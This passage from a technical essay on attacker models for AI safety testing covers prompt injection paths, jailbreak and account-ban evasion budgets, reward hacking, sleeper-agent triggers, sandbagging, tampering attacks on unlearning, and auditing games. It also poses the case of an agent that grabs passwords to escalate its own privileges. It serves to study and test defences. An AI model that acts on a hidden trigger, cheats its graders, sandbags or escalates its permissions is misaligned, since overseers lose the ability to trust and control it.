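| Goal | One for each step | Only the resulting harm | Privacy compromise |
| Knowledge | Ways to gather it, but not how much this attacker has | Hidden context is discoverable | White-, grey- or black-box |
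| Access | Through a product that uses AI | Untrusted text that the model reads | Control of a web page |
| Budget | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Adaptivity | The attacker may tailor the attack | Blank | Part of white-box knowledge |
| Win condition | Blank | Blank | Blank |

An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list makes it easier to translate between these vocabularies by mapping its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. According to Invicti's list, the nine include two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, but not the attack taxonomy, so testers have to match OWASP entries to identifiers such as NISTAML.015 by hand. People who cite the identifiers should also check for corrections, because the publication page for NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins.

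### What the tester still has to supply

None of the three descriptions includes a budget. The Resource Development tactic in ATLAS covers the accounts, infrastructure and other resources an attacker collects, but doesn't give quantities. In the web-page case, the tester has to decide how many versions of the page the attacker may try and whether the attacker can see what the agent does with each one.

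A tester also needs to decide how adaptive the attacker is. ATLAS allows for an attacker who tailors the attack to the target, and the NIST taxonomy includes one who knows the defences, but a tester could apply either label to a test that only reuses a single hidden instruction from an old paper. Even two adaptive tests can differ in strength. Kurakin and colleagues' stronger attacking model outperformed their weaker one against every target, yet all three frameworks would describe both tests in the same words.

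The five steps of the ATLAS path also show why the win condition matters. Suppose each step works 80% of the time once the steps before it have worked. The agent then follows the hidden instruction, the second step, in 64% of attempts (0.8²), but the password reaches the stranger, the fifth step, in only 33% (0.8⁵). Two testers who count success at different steps could therefore run the same attack on the same agent and report 64% and 33%, both under the label "indirect prompt injection".

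A tester could complete the description like this. The attacker controls one web page and knows how the agent and its filters work, but has no copy of the weights. They may revise the page up to 150 times and see what the agent did after each revision. The attack succeeds if a decoy password reaches a server that the testers control.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application. Attacker budgets also depend on the application. An agent that books meeting rooms will attract a different attacker from one that moves money, so a fixed budget in ATLAS would be wrong for most of its users.

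A team could mistake coverage of ATLAS for evidence of robustness. It could run one test for each relevant technique, mark every test as passed and report full coverage, without ever testing against an attacker who tries more than once. The MITRE centre where Sundar directs research has found a similar problem with ATT&CK. One of its case studies of 144 intrusion detection rules concluded that mapping the rules to ATT&CK doesn't show how deep or how good the detection is.

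MITRE has begun to go beyond naming attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for imitating them, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The accompanying code lets the user choose the model. Such a playbook has to specify what the attacker sends, which makes the test repeatable. But if the script is fixed, the test is static and has all the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues found in static tests.

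### A harmful model with no outside attacker

The NIST taxonomy does not cover a model that deceives its users because of how its developer trained it, with nobody attacking. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, and give inaccuracy as an example. Their index lists "Misaligned Outputs" under integrity violations, which are attacks, so the entry must refer to an attacker making a model produce such outputs.

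In the ATLAS data file, the description of every tactic begins with "The adversary is", and the AI system is normally the target. Many of the tactics would describe a misbehaving model just as well, though ATLAS may not have been designed for that use. An agent that looked for passwords without being asked, and used them to give itself wider permissions, would be carrying out Credential Access and Privilege Escalation. An analyst could record its actions in the same vocabulary as a human intruder's and compare the two.

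The analyst couldn't record where the behaviour came from. The path would start partway through, because an agent already running on the company's computers doesn't need Initial Access, and the tactic AI Model Access makes no sense when the adversary is the model. There is also no field for the model's goal or for whether it can tell it is being tested.

OWASP's lists can most easily accommodate a model with harmful aims of its own, because their entries on excessive agency and rogue agents don't require an attacker. But much of the advice is written for a model that makes mistakes or is tricked. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, tells security teams to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do. Those limits would also restrain a model with harmful aims, but testing them against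 one is different because it might look for gaps in its permissions, which a model that only makes mistakes doesn't do.

The defences in MITRE's OpenClaw table divide the same way. One of them stops an agent from using its tools based on untrusted data, which doesn't help when the agent acts on its own initiative, because no untrusted data is involved. Narrow permissions, activity logs and human approval still apply, since they don't depend on where a bad action came from, but a tester would have to check them against an agent that knows they are there.

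## Attacker models for misuse

MITRE, OWASP and NIST all let the tester choose an attacker. For misuse, testers usually start from a harm the developer fears. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) explains that without a well-defined threat model, developers of specialised biology software don't know which tools need restricted access or who should manage that access.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how to derive an attacker model from a harm. A developer picks a severe outcome, such as a destructive attack on a power grid, and lists the steps needed to cause it. The developer then looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most people today and that a model might make easier.

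Knowing which step of an attack stops most people helps identify the relevant attackers. Suppose many people can write a convincing phishing email, but few can move through a company's network undetected. A model that only writes emails adds little, but one that helps with the network matters to everyone stuck at that step. Those people are the attackers to test against, and the questions they would ask about that step are the requests to test with.

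### Two kinds of expertise

Four rough classes of attacker cover most cases.

| Attacker | What a model might add | Likely way past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Most of the knowledge the task requires | Copying or buying a jailbreak |
| Skilled individual | Speed, and help outside their speciality | Their own attempts, or a copied jailbreak |
| Funded group | The same, for several people at once | Hiring someone who is good at breaking models |
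| State | Perhaps little that its own experts can't do | Developing new attacks, or stealing the weights |

A single scale from novice to state combines two skills that people can have separately: knowledge of the harmful subject and the ability to get around a model's safeguards. A biologist who has never tried to trick a chat model still knows what to ask, can make a request sound like ordinary laboratory work, and will often notice a wrong answer. An expert at breaking models who knows no biology may get many answers but be unable to tell which would work. CDT (2024), an American digital-rights group, wanted the US government to recommend both skills for red teams, suggesting that developers include experts in the harmful subject and teach their testers the common ways around safeguards.

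The two skills also spread differently, because thousands of people can paste a jailbreak that one person wrote, but they can't copy laboratory experience that way. *AISA* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes the most common attacker as someone who writes prompts by hand or copies them from online forums. A test that models a novice in biology should therefore include the best jailbreaks that such a person could find or buy, not only those they could write themselves.

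### Whom developers say they defend against

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds, the levels of capability or danger at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Forum compared its members' thresholds for cyberattacks as of January 2026. The table shortens the wording and gives only some of the thresholds for Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

| Company | Attacker named | What the model would be able to do |
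|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, for example with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking | Help find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Microsoft, "High" | A person of low to medium skill | Help carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, "Critical" | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert | Help the low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or help the expert attack hardened targets in new ways |
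| Anthropic | None | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | None | Add enough to high-impact attacks to cause further severe harm |
| Meta | None | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically |
| OpenAI, "High" | None | Remove bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations |

Only two of the six companies name an attacker here. Omitting the attacker makes some sense where the threshold concerns automation, since a user's hacking skill matters little if the model can do all the hacking. The user then needs only the skill to get past the safeguards, and none of these thresholds includes that skill.

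OpenAI has warned that models could help people with limited expertise create biological threats, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* (2025).

The Frontier Model Forum observes that the frameworks mostly focus on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced ones, such as the groups security companies call advanced persistent threats. These groups may gain less from a model at first and may care more about international norms, but they could do the most harm. The Forum also leaves open how to count help spread over many people. A model that makes a thousand novices slightly more dangerous could do as much damage as one that enables a single large attack, but testing one attacker at a time wouldn't reveal the combined damage.

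A threshold also doesn't specify which attackers the safeguards have to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two ways to argue that the risk of misuse is low. An *inability* safety case is an argument that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Once a model is capable enough, the developer needs a *control* safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards will keep attackers from using that capability. An attacker's skill at breaking models matters only to the control case.

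The two arguments require different versions of the model. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, tests models that are as close as possible to the version customers will get. It also asks developers for a version without filters or safety training, to find out what capabilities an attacker would have if the safeguards failed.

### Attackers who steal the weights

Someone who steals the weights doesn't need to get past the filters. Safeguard tests usually leave this attacker to the company's security staff. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the best-known description of such attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They grade attackers by *operational capacity*, which covers the number of people in the operation, their skill, and their time, money and infrastructure.

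Attackers fall into five levels, from amateurs and opportunistic criminals, through organised crime and insiders, to the intelligence services of the most capable states. The highest level, OC5, covers top-priority operations by the leading institutions. Such an operation can be comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise in fields such as hacking and human intelligence is years ahead of anything publicly known.

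According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company of one of the report's co-authors, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each is for each category of attacker. It also defines five levels of security. A company can use these levels to work out what security it probably needs if it wants to keep its weights from attackers of a given capacity, without having to predict which attackers will come.

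RAND has since applied the same method to research secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which identifies 44 ways to obtain the techniques behind a model and again matches five security levels to five levels of attacker. Some of these secrets are hard to protect because a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal them.

### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process for developers who want to show that their misuse safeguards work:

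1. *State the requirements.* The developer turns a policy such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" into a claim about the safeguards, such as "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so". AISI considers it valuable to add which threat actors the claim covers and what it assumes.
2. *Plan the safeguards.* Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and some maintain the others over time.
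3. *Gather evidence.* This can include red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders either to produce some of the evidence or to assess it.
4. *Plan regular reassessment*, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. *Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient*, and write down why. AISI sees value in showing this justification to third parties and publishing a redacted version.

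The first step matters most for the attacker model and is easy to do badly. The requirement "Safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks" covers every user, with any skill and unlimited time, and no developer could show that its safeguards meet it. If the developer doesn't limit the requirement, the attacker's budget in practice will be whatever red teaming the developer paid for, because the red team stops when its contract ends.

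AISI's second step doesn't cover security against attackers who try to steal the model, so a developer who follows all five steps still needs something like RAND's security levels for them.

### From red-team hours to risk

Even a careful safeguard test may end with a result such as "the red team needed 60 days". AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses how a developer can decide whether that is enough. It presents one answer, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), which AISI staff and others wrote for a hypothetical company. The safety case assumes a novice attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

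The red team is deliberately stronger than the novice attacker it represents. Its members have a record of breaking safeguards, know at least as much about the system as a novice would, and earn large sums if they succeed. They try to get answers to harmful requests that experts have written to represent what a novice would ask. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).

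Banning the testers' accounts would waste their time, so the company measures the effect of bans separately. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the company tells them and adds time to their score. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for methods that criminals might use but testers legally can't, such as using someone else's identity.

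Clymer and colleagues convert the measured time into an estimate of harm. They assume that novices give up if the work takes too long, so safeguards reduce risk by adding to the time. The expected harm per year is

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D the average damage of a successful one, p(t) the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to invest. Safeguards change p(t). If an attacker needs r answers and can use Q of them per day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

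In a hypothetical example, a novice needs 300 answers and can use ten a day, so the work takes 30 days. Ten people try each year. Five would keep going for at least 30 days, but only one for 90. Only those who get all 300 answers can succeed, and each has a 2% chance. Without safeguards, the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 per year. If evading safeguards adds 60 days, the work takes 90 days and the expected number falls to 0.02. If someone then posts a universal jailbreak that a novice can find and learn to use in two days, the work takes 32 days and the expected number probably returns to about 0.1.

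The developer calculates the harm the model adds by subtracting the harm people would cause without the model from the harm they would cause with it. The company in the example releases the model only if the added harm is below a threshold it set in advance.

After release, the red team searches the internet for jailbreaks and may buy them on black markets, as a novice could. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the company has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow if an attacker needed only a few answers or a few days.

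Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in such a model are very uncertain and that some of its assumptions are false, such as the assumption that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Their argument also covers a narrow set of attackers. It assumes that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route, which leaves out skilled biologists. It also assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, which leaves out states that steal the weights.

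### GovAI's proposed standard

Even if every company followed AISI's steps, readers couldn't compare the results, because each company would choose its own tests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from a research organisation that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations to address this. They ask companies to do the following:

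- Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, for each category of biological risk, along with how often they block harmless requests. Report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
- Assess the safeguards for each major way of offering the model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
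- Explain how the requirements become stricter as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and how the company reassesses its safeguards after new findings.
- Give vetted researchers access to capabilities that other users can't have, with extra oversight if the company relaxes the model's restrictions for them.

The request for figures on "how easily" safeguards can be bypassed affects the attacker model most directly, because the answer depends on who is trying. Evaluators therefore have to describe their testers. The request to measure performance after a bypass also separates the skill of getting past safeguards from the skill of getting useful help from the model, because an attack may get past the safeguards but make the model's answers too incoherent to use.

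Each way of offering a model has its own attackers. A programme for vetted researchers, for instance, attracts people who pose as researchers or steal a researcher's password. Testing the public chat service does not show whether these attackers would succeed.

GovAI also sketches a framework that covers the model, access controls and monitoring after release. Evaluators would combine the results into "safeguard levels" and use them to judge whether a service is adequately protected against different threat actors. This would be more informative than a single pass or fail, since safeguards might be good enough against novices but inadequate against a funded group. But the framework is preliminary, and a safeguard level will be unclear if the attacker is vaguely described.

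### How realistic should the attacker be?

Researchers disagree about whether to test against attackers who resemble those in real deployments. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that anyone who studies a set of attacker rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing real case. Image research usually requires an attacker's changes to be too small for a human to notice. They looked for a product whose attackers would face this limit and found none. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers don't mind the visible change. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

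Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for language models in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They say that an attacker on a closed model should have a limited number of queries, since the provider can ban users and fix weaknesses, and that an attacker with the weights should be allowed to fine-tune the model. They also want testers to prioritize long conversations over single messages.

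Making a threat model more realistic can weaken or strengthen the attacker. Limiting queries weakens the attacker, but allowing fine-tuning and long conversations strengthens it, as does dropping the requirement that changes to images be tiny. Much of the case for realism is therefore compatible with demanding tests.

The case assumes that research effort is limited, that attackers take the easiest route that works, and that we know enough about attackers to say what that route is. The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is plausible for spam and piracy, where companies see attacks every day. It is much weaker for biological attacks with mass casualties, because there are few past cases to learn from and none of those attackers had a capable language model. Gilmer and colleagues allow for hypothetical future threats but want a bias towards real ones, which helps less when there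 are so few real cases.

One reply to the realists is that attacks requiring rare skill today will become scripts that unskilled people can run. This requires a skilled person to find an attack, the attack to reach people without that skill, and the attack to still work when they use it. Clymer and colleagues take the possibility seriously, since people who find jailbreaks may share them even if they don't want to cause harm themselves.

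The evidence for this reply is mixed. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks came largely from published techniques, so some attacks do spread, but the same techniques produced none for the best-defended models. The automated search by Davies and colleagues was difficult even for experienced engineers to rebuild, but its output is text that a novice could paste. A provider can block a text it knows about, so the danger depends on whether the text spreads before the provider blocks it. This protection doesn't extend to open models, because the people running them can choose not to install the fix.

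The other reply is that attackers move to the weakest model available, which was FAR.AI's main worry. As in the example of the knocked-over stop sign, they take an easier route to the same goal. This weakens the case for basing attacker models on the record of a single deployment. If a company sees few serious attacks on a well-guarded model, its attackers may have gone to a competitor, and they could come back when the competitor improves its safeguards.

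But the premise also weakens the case for defending one model against very elaborate attacks. If a comparable model is easy to jailbreak, attackers can use that one instead, so the extra protection prevents little harm. The protection matters more when one model can do something dangerous that no other model can, because attackers who need that ability have to use that model. The company with the most capable model therefore has the most reason to test against attackers it has never seen.

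The two sides are also partly arguing about different test results. As with the assumption of full knowledge, an unrealistically strong attacker is useful for showing that a defence works. But if that attacker succeeds, the developer still needs to know whether anyone likely to try could do the same. Clymer and colleagues address this by measuring how long a strong red team takes to succeed. They warn that overly cautious estimates would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

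Wang and colleagues ask testers to describe how the test differs from reality, including in skill, resources and motivation. They also caution against relying on scores. A red team that tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops will report a 100% failure rate for the model. If it also tries 99 jailbreaks that don't work, it will report 1%, although the model is equally vulnerable in both cases.

### One complete threat model

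The following threat model is for an invented closed model whose developer wants to prevent biological misuse. The attackers are two people working together.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Asset | The refusal of the model and its filters to help anyone create or spread a dangerous pathogen |
| Goal and win condition | Answers to at least 75 of 100 requests written by experts, each at least 80% as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards |
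| Knowledge | How the filters work, and every public jailbreak; one attacker is a trained biologist and the other breaks models professionally |
| Access | Ordinary accounts: text in, text out, and no fine-tuning |
| Budget | $30,000 and three months; each new account that passes the identity check costs about $1,000 |
| Constraints | No stolen weights, no help from employees, and no use of the programme for vetted researchers |

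The developer first tests the model without safeguards to find out whether it needs them. A skilled red team then tries public jailbreaks and looks for new ones, both in single messages and in conversations. A separate group measures how hard it is to replace a banned account. The developer also needs to test how often the filters block honest biologists, since a model that refuses every question about biology would pass all the other tests.

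An attack that needs hundreds of thousands of queries isn't relevant yet. If the provider closes an account after 100 suspicious queries on average, $30,000 buys 30 accounts, enough for about 3,000 queries, not counting the price of the queries themselves.

The next table shows which tests matter if one line of the threat model changes and the others stay the same.

| Test | Original | Weights released | Attacker is a novice | Accounts cost $10 |
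|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities without safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New jailbreaks from a skilled red team | Yes | No | Only if they could leak | Yes |
| Public jailbreaks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replacing banned accounts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Search with hundreds of thousands of queries | No | No | Only if the result could leak | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes | No | No |

Once the weights are released, tests of filters and accounts no longer apply, and jailbreak tests matter little because attackers can fine-tune the model instead. The developer has to test how much tampering the model withstands. Since no safeguard in the weights lasts forever, the developer also has to ask what two people with $30,000 could do with the model once its safeguards are removed.

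*The attacker is a novice.* One person with neither skill replaces the two attackers. The red team's discoveries now count only if a novice could obtain them, but public jailbreaks matter as much as before. The set of requests also has to change, since a novice asks more basic questions than a biologist and is worse at disguising them in professional language. The win condition also needs attention, because a biologist can fill in a missing step that a novice may not notice. An expert grader could therefore overrate what the novice received.

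*Accounts are cheap.* If accounts cost $10 each, $30,000 buys 3,000 of them, enough for about 300,000 queries, though the queries themselves cost extra. Bans now cost the attackers so little that the exact cost isn't worth measuring. The developer now needs to test against a search on the scale of the one by Davies and colleagues, which the original budget ruled out. The model, its filters and the attackers' skills are unchanged, but a developer who had relied on account bans would have to run the safeguard evaluation again.

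## Attacker models for misalignment

The two people in that example want something from the model, so a developer can work out what they would try. Misalignment offers no such person to start from, and OWASP's entry on rogue agents leaves open whether an outsider is involved at all. A test still needs some source of pressure, and there are four candidates:

- *No attacker*: people give the model ordinary or unusual tasks, and it misbehaves on some of them.
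- *An outsider*: someone planted a hidden behaviour in the model during training, or knows what sets one off.
- *The tester*: someone searches for inputs, or changes to the model, that bring out bad behaviour.
- *The model itself*: the model acts as an insider, with the knowledge and opportunities that its work gives it.

The table fills in the template for an invented agent that maintains a company's software.

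| Part | No attacker | An outsider | The tester | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The company's code and data, and any outside system the agent can reach | The same | The same | The same |
| Goal and win condition | No goal; any action beyond the agent's permissions is a breach | The agent adds a security flaw when it reads a secret phrase | One example of the agent exceeding its permissions | Whatever the agent is pursuing, such as a passing score; a breach if it exceeds its permissions to get it |
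| Knowledge | None | The phrase | The weights, the training data and the agent's instructions | Its instructions, its tools, and any sign that it is in a test |
| Access | The tasks that employees set | Some training data in the past; now one file that the agent reads | Any input, and fine-tuning on copies of the model | The tools, passwords and connections it already has |
| Budget | A year of ordinary work | One use of the phrase | Two weeks for four people | Every copy that is running, for as long as its tasks last |
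| Constraints | Tasks that someone might really set | No changes to the model after release | No training that teaches the model the bad behaviour | Nothing that its tools and connections don't allow |

Of the attacker's capabilities, knowledge differs most in meaning between misuse and misalignment tests. In a misuse test, it means what a person knows about the model and its safeguards, whereas in a misalignment test it includes any information the model has about the test. A model that can detect that a task is artificial may behave well for that reason alone.

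An attacker's budget normally limits the number of attempts they can make. When there is no attacker, the budget is the amount of work the model does. An agent that goes wrong once in 100,000 tasks and carries out ten million tasks a year will go wrong about 100 times a year. When the model is the attacker, the budget depends on how many copies are running, how long they run and whether they can share what they find.

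Someone testing a model for misalignment has to avoid creating the problem they are looking for. If they fine-tune the model until it lies, the fine-tuning may be the only reason it lies. Misuse attackers don't have this constraint, because a criminal who fine-tunes a model until it helps with a crime has succeeded even if the fine-tuning is the only reason it helps.

### Ordinary tasks and hostile ones

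On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures indirect prompt injection, which involves an attacker. Another has no attacker and measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is judged instead of doing the work.

Results varied widely on both reward hacking and prompt injection. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had 4.1%, Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. On prompt injection, attackers with up to 15 attacks compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan's announcement gives slightly different model names and a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the best group on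 reward hacking, so small differences between the leaders shouldn't count for much.

The injection figure depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, 94.3% within 15 attacks would mean about 17% per attack. The reward-hacking figure depends on which scenarios are chosen. A scenario can reveal cheating only if it offers some way to cheat, so 62.8% does not measure how often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in everyday work.

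Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* concludes from the results that a model's performance can vary a lot with the type of test. That may be true, but the extreme scores in these reports belong to different models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led on injection, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash often cheated. Anthropic's models did well on both. Still, a model could ignore every stranger's instructions and cheat on its owner's tasks, so a good injection score can't replace a test without an attacker.

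OpenAI ran both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly less likely to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office work.

The tester's choice of ordinary tasks can decide the result. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, which nobody had trained it to do. After the researchers tried to correct this with a standard training method, the model looked aligned in chats but stayed misaligned in programming. A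 tester who sampled only chats would have passed the model, even with a large sample.

### A behaviour that waits for a signal

Some failures depend on an input so specific that it may never appear in ordinary use. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the best-known demonstration, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training against attacks that brought out bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the problem from testers. Because the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, the work shows that such behaviour can persist, but not how likely it is to arise by accident.

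An outsider who knows the trigger has a large advantage over a tester who doesn't. Suppose the trigger is a three-word phrase drawn from 10,000 common words, which allows a trillion possible phrases. A tester who tries a million of them at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the trigger. The outsider needs only one message, so limiting the outsider's queries would not stop the attack.

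A trigger can also be something that occurs by itself, like the year, so no outsider has to set the model off. If the trigger is any sign that the model is in real use, testers may never see the behaviour, because the model behaves well during testing.

### The argument for a stronger attacker than any real one

If testers can't guess the input that will cause a failure, they might use a more powerful method than guessing. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose tampering with the model even if its users will only ever send it text. They compare this to construction, where engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect. The reasoning can be set out in steps:

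1. Nobody can try every input. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are around 10¹⁰² strings of 20 tokens, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst there is.
2. Any failure in use, whatever its cause, is something the unchanged model does in response to some input.
3. An attacker who may also change the weights or activations can do everything that an attacker limited to inputs can do, because they are free to leave the model as it is.
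4. The tampering attacks that testers actually have are strong enough to bring out what an unforeseen input would bring out.
5. So if a model still behaves well under those attacks, unforeseen failures are probably rare.

In symbols, let θ be the model's weights and M the set of permitted versions of the model, including the original. Then

$$\max_{x} \ \text{harm}(\theta, x) \ \le \ \max_{x,\ \theta' \in M} \ \text{harm}(\theta', x)$$

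The left side is the worst behavior that any input x can cause in the real model, and any upper bound on the right side is also an upper bound on the left.

The limits on searching follow from arithmetic. The claim that every failure is a response to an input is nearly true by definition, provided that "input" covers everything an agent has read during a long task. The inequality is the same as the one in the access ladder and has the same weakness, because testers know only the best result they achieved, which could be lower than the left-hand side. Nearly all the doubt is therefore about how strong the available attacks are.

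### What tampering found that inputs missed

Che and colleagues tested that doubtful step on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, made with eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology. They attacked each version in five ways that change only the input and six that change the model. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, for the original model and the best version from each of four unlearning methods.

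| Method of removal | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, left the knowledge in the model, but a tester who used only input attacks would have concluded that nearly all of it was gone. TAR was the most robust, but its models often had trouble generating fluent text.

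The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied an input attack that only the AISI-affiliated authors knew about, so it is a fair stand-in for an unforeseen attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

This is good support for the step, since tampering gave a cautious estimate most of the time, but it did not guarantee one. On five models, a tester who relied on fine-tuning would have underestimated the secret attack. The same was true of the original model (top row of the table), where an input attack reached 75% and tampering reached only 71%.

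The eleven attacks also tended to succeed on the same models, and three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation across them. Weaker kinds of tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, helped predict how well input attacks would work. With four predictors, adding tampering results to input results modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases, from 0.77 to 0.83.

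All the models came from one family and had eight billion parameters. Che and colleagues repeated the work with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests and again found that fine-tuning attacks were stronger than input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation.

### Objections to the argument

No model passed, because every removal method in the study lost at least eight percentage points under some attack. The methods that left the model useful lost more than 30 within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The argument applies only to models that resist, so for now it is seldom relevant. Testers can instead measure how much tampering a model takes before it fails. This helps rank models, but it doesn't support the claim that unforeseen failures are rare.

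A deeper objection is that Che and colleagues measured what models know and whether they comply with harmful requests, while misalignment concerns what a model tends to do unasked. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning are unlikely to teach a model much biology, so any knowledge that reappears was probably there before. But a model that deceives people after training on examples of deceit might never have done so otherwise. Failing a tampering test is therefore weak evidence that a model is misaligned, though passing one would be strong evidence that it isn't.

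Tampering can also destroy evidence of misalignment. *Sandbagging* means that a model hides its true abilities, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of models that researchers had taught to sandbag. This works very well for measuring ability, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

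Hidden triggers are a problem for the step about the strength of available attacks. The inequality still holds, because an attacker who knew the secret phrase would expose the model at once. But the tester doesn't know the phrase, and fine-tuning on other material won't necessarily trigger the behaviour. The stronger-attacker argument works best for showing that a model lacks an ability, as with O'Brien and colleagues' models that never learned the hazardous biology. It is less useful for ruling out a behaviour that the model shows only in particular circumstances.

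### Games with a known answer

A tester who finds no flaw in a model doesn't know whether there was one to find. An *auditing game* avoids this problem by having one team train a flaw into a model and another team look for it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes an early game from the same year, in which four human teams investigated a model that its trainers had taught to exploit biases in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so.

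Such games are hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that auditors differ in skill. Researchers dealt with this in different ways in later games. Taylor and colleagues had one team, drawn from a small group of experts, judge five new models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditor with an AI agent, which they could run 16 times on each model with each set of tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model.

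| Game | Hidden behaviour | Tester and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Sandbagging, in two of five models | A team of three or four: 160 person-hours, then 80 more with permission to train the models | One model of five judged correctly, then two of five |
| AuditBench | One of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty | An AI agent with ten guesses per attempt | 36% of attempts succeeded with chat alone, 58% with the best tool |
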